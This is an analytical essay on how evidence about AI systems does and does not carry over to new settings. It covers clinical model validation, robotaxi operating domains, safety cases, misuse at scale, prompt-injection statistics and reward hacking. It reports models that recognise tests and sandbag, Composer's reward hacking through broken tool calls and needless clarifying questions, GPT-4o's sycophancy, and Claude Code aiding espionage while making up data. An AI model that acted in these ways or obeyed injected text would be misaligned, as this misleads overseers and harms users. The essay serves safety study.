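A single notorious product might be a poor guide to clinical AI in general. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse. Only 84 of them, or 14.7%, tested a model at a hospital whose data had not been used to build it. In those tests the AUC fell by a modest 0.037 on average, but the spread is more worrying. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, the worst lost 0.391, and about one in twenty gained more than 0.05. A buyer cannot tell in advance which of these results a given hospital will get. Of the validated studies, 83% used data from one or both of two public US databases, so much of this evidence rests on the same few datasets.

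A model can also fail in a new setting while its AUC stays high. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but clinics act on a cut-off, which may stop working in a new setting even if the ranking holds. In *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the pooled AUC in outside tests was still 0.91. Pooled sensitivity was 0.68, compared with 0.81 in the main analysis, and its likely range in a further new setting was 0.25 to 0.94. At 0.25, a model would miss three in four affected women. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that sensitivity in image analysis usually dropped only a little, while specificity and calibration (whether a stated risk of 10% really means one case in ten) often got worse.

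*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* seems right to treat some loss of performance at a new site as normal rather than as a sign that something has gone wrong. It makes sense to match the amount of testing to the planned use. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes that a hospital which will use a model only on its own patients should test it on its own later patients, while a model meant for many institutions needs tests across institutions. After testing on stored records and before clinical use, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but no clinician sees its output. Mass General Brigham ran its sepsis model this way for almost six months before deciding whether to use it. A silent trial takes some staff time and computing but puts no patient at risk from a bad alarm.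 Its main weakness is that it can't show how doctors would react to the alarms.

### Robotaxis and their operating limits

Makers of automated vehicles list the conditions under which their test results apply, which hospitals seldom do for the models they use. The list is called the operational design domain. The company claims to have evidence that the car is safe under those conditions, and the car should not drive itself under any others. Expanding the domain means adding a condition to the list, and each addition raises the question of how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

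Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, usually enters a city with trained staff behind the wheel, then runs driverless cars for its own employees, and only later carries the public. Its published crash figures let readers see how evidence builds up behind an expansion. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, regardless of fault. It compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, so dangerous roads raise the human benchmark as well as the cars' own risk. Waymo does its own analysis, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that the crash data goes to federal safety authorities.

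These results are strong for the five areas combined but much weaker for any recently added area. According to Waymo's city totals, Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles account for about 89% of the miles, while Atlanta accounts for 8.6 million miles, or about 3%. The 95% figure corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 58 expected from human drivers and about three from Waymo. At that average rate, human drivers would have had fewer than two serious crashes over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles, with about a one-in-six chance of having none. Even if Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, that would therefore be weak evidence about serious injuries. A record with no injury crashes of any kind would be much stronger evidence, because human drivers would have had roughly 30 over the same distance.

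Waymo has been careful not to draw conclusions about a new city from too little driving. In September 2025 it had no federally reportable crashes in Atlanta, but Waymo (2025) left the city out of its comparison because the cars had driven too few miles there. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in June 2026, in an analysis covering 220 million miles through March. By then the public had been riding there for about a year. A company that opens a city before it has city-specific evidence on rare crashes is relying on its record elsewhere, on simulation and on test drives. It has little choice, since it needs to operate in the city to accumulate enough miles, but it should state explicitly that it is relying on this other evidence.

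New driving conditions raise the same problem as new cities. An earlier version of Waymo's data page used human crash rates on surface streets. That comparison offers little guidance about freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile and happen at higher speed. Waymo began taking public riders on freeways in late 2025. Quartz also reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. A 95% reduction in Phoenix and Los Angeles therefore can't be used to predict results on unmapped country roads in snow, though this limit is not a flaw in the data.

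Testing can also miss problems within the listed domain. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty cases in which Waymo cars drove past a school bus that had stopped for children, which state law forbids. Some of these happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. In December the company filed a recall, which for these cars means a software update. Austin was on Waymo's list and school buses are common there, but a list of places and weather does not show which situations the developer has tested in them. Crash statistics also omit illegal passes that hit nobody. Other situations, such as the power cut that stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco that December, are too rare for most trials to include.

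### Are narrow systems easier to assure?

Unlike with a general-purpose model, people can say in advance what counts as a failure of a driving system or a sepsis model, and then count the failures. Relins and Birks (2026) build a theory of assurance on this difference in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing in the United Kingdom.

Their argument starts from how developers make a narrow tool. To train a face matcher, the developer must define the task, collect examples with the right answers attached and choose a measure of error. This work also produces most of what a safety test needs. An auditor can calculate the error rate, break it down by ethnicity or age, and vary the inputs to see which ones affect the result. The output is a score or a match, so it is fairly clear where the tool's contribution ends and the officer's judgement begins.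 Building such tools is also slow and expensive, which keeps their number small enough for regulators to follow.

With a general-purpose model, a police force can skip all of this by writing a prompt, for example one asking for summaries of witness statements. No single correct summary exists to compare the output with, and a summary can mislead by omitting an important detail even if every sentence in it is true. Bias may appear in the choice of words, as when a model describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and error rates will not reveal it. If an officer asks for reasons, the model produces fluent ones, but these may have little to do with what determined the output. Checking a summary properly takes away the time it saved, because the officer has to read the whole statement.

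Relins and Birks are right about what is lost, but they overrate narrow tools. They claim that when systems perform the same core task, findings from one deployment generalise to others. The first Epic model performed the same task in every hospital, yet its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Having to specify the right answer also does not ensure that the specification is good, since Epic specified it precisely but chose something that hospitals did not need. Narrowness did make the failure measurable, because each patient either had sepsis or did not, by a stated definition, and the Michigan researchers could count the model's errors. This advantage is smaller than the one Relins and Birks describe but still large, since a police force whose summaries omit important details may never find out.

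They also hold that any system built on a general-purpose model inherits its problems, however narrowly it is packaged. That seems too strong for some uses. If a force restricts a model to sorting incoming reports into five categories and discards any other output, it can label a few thousand past reports and measure the model's error rate much as it would for a purpose-built classifier. It would still lack, for example, knowledge of the training data and any assurance that the vendor's next version will behave the same, and it would need to repeat the measurement after each update. Errors are hardest to measure when the output is open-ended prose or a series of actions, as with the shopkeeping agents, and people most want general-purpose models for these uses.

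The paper recommends that a public body prefer a narrow tool where it can build one, and write down its reasons where it can't. Both recommendations follow fairly directly from the paper's argument. The third, to pause operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have methods and findings for specific police tasks, is harder to judge because some of those findings can come only from real police work. Silent trials could provide them during a pause. A force could run a model on live reports and have specialists compare its summaries with their own, without letting any decision depend on the model's summaries.

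### Writing the limits into the claim

If evidence holds only under certain conditions, a safety claim should name them. A safety case is supposed to do this, but its description of the system's use and environment may be vague.

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found in about four person-months of work on the safety case.

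DeepMind had written that the case applied to "internal deployment" but had not defined the term. The reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. Internal deployment might mean use by a group of researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Test results that are adequate for the first reading could be far from adequate for the second, because an error in a research notebook poses a very different risk from an error in an Android update. DeepMind also did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and filters, or how long the conclusion would remain valid. The missing time limit matters because the safety argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which the developer has reason to strengthen because it also makes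 a product more useful.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. No one involved was hiding anything. The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the premise. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss falls below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had meant it as research. They still praised its clarity and its openness, which allowed them to find the gaps.

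A more routine remedy would be to attach a short scope statement to each safety claim. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that a leading machine-learning conference require one. Researchers who claim that a model is safe enough, or below some threshold of danger, would list every such claim, state its scope and say what an outsider would need to check it. They would also declare sources of doubt, including later changes to the model and differences between the test setting and actual use. If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel could examine it. If even that is impossible, the paper could keep the claim as background but could not use it to conclude that the model is fit for release.

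For a chatbot, such a statement might limit the result to this version of the model, answering single questions in English without web access. A company that later added web access or launched in Brazil could immediately see that the result no longer covered its product. However, the proposal would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, and developers announce many of their safety claims in their own documents. It also depends on people noticing that a condition has changed, which is easy when a product launches in a new city but harder when a supplier quietly updates a model.

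### Rehearsing the new setting

Developers can also try to bring the new setting into the test, most simply by replaying real traffic. In December 2025 OpenAI described tests built from past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The tester deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write one in its place. Reviewers or another model can then count how often the new replies go wrong, before any user has seen one. These conversations are much closer to what people really ask than invented questions are, and they include typing errors, half-finished thoughts and odd requests that a test author would be unlikely to think of.

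Replaying old traffic does not remove distribution shift, because the traffic comes from the old product's users. If Anthropic had replayed its staff's messages to a newer shopkeeper model, the test would have included many requests for tungsten cubes but no messages from *Wall Street Journal* reporters. If the new model answers differently, a real user would also reply differently, but the old transcript contains only the reply to the old answer. Replay is harder still with agents, because someone has to simulate the web pages, suppliers and payment systems they interact with. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors, lists better tests of agents' real-world reliability as still needed.

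Another problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them and then behave differently. This weakens all the tests, though it affects replay less than the others. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite this finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a reason safety testing before release has become harder. In the notation above, the input x now contains a clue to whether the case is real. Even if test cases match real cases in every other respect, the system's behaviour on the tests no longer represents its behaviour in use.

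Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Testers will see harm in only 0.1% of their cases, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low. Testers could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but a model can recognise one without saying so. Recognising a test can also lead a model to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a problem for a safety case like DeepMind's, which relies on a model's poor results in tests of stealth and situational awareness, because a model with enough of both might do badly on purpose.

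Narrow systems mostly don't behave differently when tested. A sepsis score is the same calculation whether or not anyone is studying it, so a hospital only needs to worry about whether the patients studied are representative. For general-purpose models, testing on real conversations helps because they contain few of the clues that reveal an artificial test. A silent run on live requests from the new setting, in which nobody acts on the outputs, is better because it also uses the right population. But an agent has to act before anyone can see what its actions lead to. If the tester lets a purchasing agent send real orders, the trial is no longer silent. If the tester simulates the supplier instead, an implausible price or an email address that looks made up may reveal the test.

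## What changes when anyone can use the system?

Testing a system on past conversations shows a developer how it handles existing users, but wide release brings in different people, even if the model, tools and filters stay the same. A hospital or an office can check who its users are, bind them by contract, watch what they do and take away their logins. Anyone can choose to use a public service, and a fraud ring or a spy agency has a strong reason to look for a capable system. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper had a mild version of this problem when newspaper reporters replaced its usual customers.

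### The arithmetic of misuse

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is hostile, that each hostile user makes 100 attempts at something harmful, and that safeguards stop 99.9% of those attempts. These figures are invented to show the effect of scale alone.

| | Confined deployment | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 50 million |
| Hostile users, on average | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| Harmful attempts | 5 | 500,000 |
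| Attempts that succeed | 0.005 | 500 |

The confined deployment has about a one-in-twenty chance of including a hostile user. The public service has thousands of hostile users, who succeed 500 times even though the safeguards rarely fail. To reduce the expected number of successes to 0.005, as in the confined deployment, the developer would need safeguards that let through only one attempt in 100 million.

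Using the same share of hostile users in both columns probably makes the wide release look safer than it is. Vetting lowers that share among known customers, and a system known for being good at breaking into networks attracts a larger share of hostile strangers.

The table can also mislead because attempts are not independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested repeated attempts at prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text, such as text hidden in a web page, hijacks an AI system that reads it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got past Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Presumably some targets were easy to break into and others resisted every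 attempt.

Dependence between attempts doesn't change the average of 500 successes, but it changes what a developer should prepare for. One service might see about 500 separate successes, while another might have a 99.9% chance of seeing none and a 0.1% chance that a single flaw lets all 500,000 attempts through. The developer of the second service could go years without an incident and then face a disaster.

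The average rises if someone publishes a method that works. If the method succeeds half the time, the 5,000 hostile users need about two tries each, and the 99.9% figure no longer applies because it was measured before the method was public. The outcome then depends on how fast the developer notices and fixes the flaw.

Successes also differ in how much harm they do. A user who gets past a filter may get only what a search engine would have given them. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that hostile users were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Even if 499 of the 500 successes are of this kind, the remaining one may do more harm than all the others together.

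### People who mean harm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The AI often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the ten days after it detected the operation.

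Less organised attackers soon used similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users of these methods range from state services to lone individuals. The cases also include fraud, surveillance of dissidents and weapons development.

Skill has become a poor guide to which users are dangerous. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the percentages may not hold for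 all attackers. The findings are in some tension with OpenAI's earlier view that AI mostly adds speed, because a novice who can now carry out the later stages of an attack has gained an ability, even if experts already had it.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of users is hostile. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half (Anthropic, 2025). But it also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using the service from unsupported countries, so most of those accounts may have been unrelated to crime or espionage. Banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans. The totals also exclude anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

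Each provider sees only part of a malicious operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who combine AI with websites and social media accounts and may use different companies' models at different stages. An outside tip can therefore matter as much as a provider's own monitoring. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that, after a lead from WhatsApp, it began investigating a Cambodia-based group running investment and romance scams.

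Vetting establishes who owns an account but not who is using it. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting the company would not have stopped them.

### People who mean well

Many people use a system for things its developer did not plan, without meaning harm. Anthropic's own staff used an AI-run snack shop to order metal cubes. On a public service the stakes can be much higher. A parent may ask a general chatbot to work out a child's dose of medicine, or someone in despair may confide in an assistant they first opened to draft a letter. Anthropic has a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A firm would have little need for one if only its radiologists used the tool, to read scans.

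One risk of wide release is that people will rely on the system for tasks that nobody has tested. A filter that looks for hostile intent will miss these cases because the users have none. In a workplace, training and a supervisor may catch the problem, but a member of the public at home has neither. Developers leave such cases out of their threat reports because the users are not attacking anyone, and much less is known about how often they end badly than about how often companies ban spies.

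### Hostile text from outside

Vetting users doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a trustworthy user's agent can still read instructions planted by someone else. For example, an employee may ask an agent to summarise a web page where a stranger has hidden instructions to forward private files. An agent confined to one office is exposed as soon as it reads the open web or email from outside, and the damage depends largely on what it can do. Wide release makes the attack more rewarding, because one planted page can reach many people's agents. If a million agents read the page and it hijacked 0.1% of them, the attacker would control 1,000.

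Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that tested the model only as a coding agent would therefore learn very little about its exposure when the same model operates office software.

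Safeguards have greatly improved these figures. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, an adaptive attacker given up to 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 by itself, and in 1.4% after the company added improved safeguards. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

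A result of zero in the 129 scenarios does not show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers will also try things that the testers did not. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Customers have few published results for comparing how well products resist prompt injection. VentureBeat compared what developers had published after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for four kinds of use (tools, coding, operating a computer and browsing). OpenAI had published them for one, connections to other software, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

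### Safeguards in place of confinement

A developer that can't choose its users can still limit what the system does for them. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has restrictions on dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those restrictions lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

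Fable's restrictions work through classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a classifier stops Fable from answering. The older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, users got practically the same performance as Mythos 5.

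This design still uses confinement, but for a few abilities instead of the whole product. A vetted security firm gets the model without the cyber restrictions. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with the cyber ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own cyber-capable models.

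With GPT-3, OpenAI approved customers before giving them access and limited what they could build. Anthropic instead lists what Fable's users may not do. This gives users far more freedom, but any dangerous use that Anthropic fails to anticipate is open to everyone.

The public product, Fable 5, contains dangerous abilities and depends on classifiers to keep users from reaching them. In its safety documentation for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced hostile groups. It also found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers detected such tasks and handed them to Opus 4.8.

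The filter mostly inconveniences innocent people. If, hypothetically, one user in 10,000 were hostile and each user had one session, a 5% fallback rate would affect 500 users, at most one of them hostile. A request from a hospital's security team can look just like one from a criminal, and Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious. It has since reduced the number of blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with a 60% drop for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop doesn't show whether that is true, because either a more accurate classifier or a more lenient one would produce fewer blocks.

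Monitoring has to supplement the filter, since an attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. However, according to its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, certain vetted security customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data. Vetting has partly replaced monitoring for these customers, which makes a stolen login more dangerous.

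### When the weights are open

This arrangement fails once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer monitor or recall the model. The classifiers are separate programs, so users can leave them out. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, the released model will still refuse them at first, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it until it no longer does.

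For anyone willing to remove the safeguards, the 99.9% in the table would fall to nearly zero, and nearly all of the 500,000 attempts would get through. The harm would depend on what the model can do and on other defences, such as a bank's own security. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed. Losing the safeguards hardly matters if the model can't help with anything dangerous, but the case for releasing a model like Mythos 5 to the public depends on them.

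A closed model's abilities can also spread indirectly through distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers. Anthropic warns that the resulting copies could be released without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop such copying, but the safety concern is reasonable because a model trained on Fable's answers doesn't come with Fable's classifiers.

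### Faults and uses that strangers find

Opening a system also brings in people who find faults that its developer missed. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested it internally, hired outside specialists and ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards within days of the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to the US administration. Anthropic suspended the model for a time before adding new safeguards.

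This is good evidence that internal testing and a bounty are not enough, but weaker evidence for opening a system to everyone. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic with its own security researchers, and Anthropic could have given such a company more time with the model before the launch. The bounty result may also have been accurate within its scope, because a method that unlocks only some forbidden tasks isn't universal.

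Outsiders' claims also need checking. Eduard Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic responded to a researcher who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. The company concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an independent assessment would carry more weight.

After the Amazon episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for such findings. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much ability a bypass unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A simple count of successes would miss how much harm each one does and how far the method could spread. Anthropic also planned a new reporting programme and published a list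 of the cyber harms that Fable's classifiers are and are not meant to prevent, so that researchers can tell a fault from a deliberate choice. People who report flaws for payment may still be attackers. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

The other claimed benefit of wide release is that strangers put a system to good uses its developer would not have arranged. When Fable 5 came out, about 200 organisations had access to the restricted programme. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues that an ability held by so few "barely moves the needle for the industry", and that defenders need to be able to use it on their own systems. His argument has some force, because small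 software firms outside the programme also need to find bugs in their products. Mozilla, which has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to find bugs in its Firefox browser, says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. Fable does not fully meet the smaller firms' need, because its classifiers block much of the security work that Boehm has in mind.

Anthropic's business customers can now have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through its Claude Security product, even if they haven't joined the vetting programme. This gives many more defenders the stronger model's help without open-ended access to it, but only for a use that Anthropic has already thought of.

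## What changes when the system keeps learning from its users?

When a developer keeps retraining a system on what its users do, every user has a small influence on how it treats everyone else, usually without knowing it. A hostile user can therefore affect the system the next person gets. Without retraining, the next person gets the same system as before, although a hostile user can still do harm with it.

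Users react to the model's outputs, for example by keeping a piece of code, clicking a thumbs-up, or giving up and leaving. The developer's software converts these reactions into a reward, a number that is higher for outputs the developer wants more of. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, a method called reinforcement learning (RL). The developer deploys the new version, and users' reactions to its new behaviour become the data for the next round of training.

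A model that keeps learning from its users helps to cause the data it learns from, which makes that data hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital retrains a sepsis alarm on its own records. A doctor responds to an alarm by treating the patient early, and the patient never becomes septic. The record shows an alarm without sepsis, and retraining on it will make the model less likely to raise the alarm for similar patients.

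### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs a fast version of this loop. In March 2026 it described how it trains Composer, its coding agent, on its customers' work. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not. Training on real sessions avoids guessing how that person would react.

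Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust the model's parameters, and tests the result on several benchmarks, including its own, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

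The loop is fast for a technical reason. Feedback on older versions of the model may concern habits it has already lost, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Slowing the loop to give reviewers more time would therefore increase that risk.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error with these figures. Dissatisfied messages will fall if the agent improves, but also if annoyed users stop complaining and do the work themselves. An edit that stays in the code has probably been useful, but an unnoticed security flaw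 can stay there too.

### Do users expose the faults?

RL often leads to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Cursor reports two cases in Composer.

Cursor's Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so broken calls never received a negative reward. When Composer tried a hard task and failed, it did receive a negative reward, which made similar attempts less likely. Composer therefore began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It didn't need anything like a human motive to learn this. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

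The other fault was that Composer could avoid being penalized for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor has not published the reward function, but suppose, for illustration, that a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 70% chance of being good scores 0.4 on average, so editing is better than asking. At a 30% chance, the average is −0.4 and asking is better. Up to a point, customers would want an agent to behave this way. But a reward like this does not penalize unnecessary questions, and Cursor says the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if left unchecked. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

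Cursor argues that real-time RL makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object. Cursor says each hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report". Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives some support for this in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks it has learned work there. Such tricks are less useful with a real customer.

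The two faults do not support the argument very well. Cursor caught the excess questions by tracking the share of responses that contained edits, and it does not explain how it found the broken tool calls. A single clarifying question looks reasonable to the user who receives it, so only someone with figures for many users can see that the questions are increasing. Jackson and colleagues also claim that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward truly captures what users want, and reward hacking happens because the reward does not. The account is also Cursor's own, and it covers only the faults that Cursor found.

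The argument is most convincing for faults that users notice quickly. Composer gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, which is more than enough time for a programmer to be annoyed by code that won't run. But a subtle security flaw may not cause trouble until months later, long after the model was rewarded for the edit.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which it retrained at intervals rather than every few hours. The update's main fault was sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and many users enjoyed it. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down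 clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

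The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the model, so it relied partly on the same clicks that training had just started to reward. A larger trial could still have missed the problem, because approval was the wrong thing to measure. The trial also could not show what happened weeks later to someone who acted on bad advice. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

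Real use did expose the fault within days, as Cursor could fairly point out, but by then it had reached everyone, and a few testers had sensed it earlier. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and will add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment by Meta with the same kind of reward. Meta trained a model to predict which of its Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. It also trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward. Hearts from live users rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight and by 28% with a heavy weight. Average scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with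 the heavy weight.

The chatbot's replies became bubblier. When Han and colleagues trained it too heavily, it also began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a goodbye would have been a good predictor of a heart. The prediction model also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because users seldom reward a chatbot for saying no. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to offset the effect.

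*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains this kind of drift mathematically. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on paid raters, but the argument applies to users' clicks as well. Consider questions on which the user is wrong. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reward. In a standard model of training, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training. The share of agreeing answers then starts to change at the rate

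Cov(A, r) = p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of other answers),

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training. If p is 10% and the agreeing answers score one point higher on average, the share initially rises by 9 percentage points per unit of β. Raters don't need to like flattery every time, since a small average gap is enough to start the drift. In the paper's computational experiments such gaps were common, and they caused drift in every configuration. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from growing. To apply it, a developer has to be able to recognise when an answer endorses the user's belief.

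### Learning whom to manipulate

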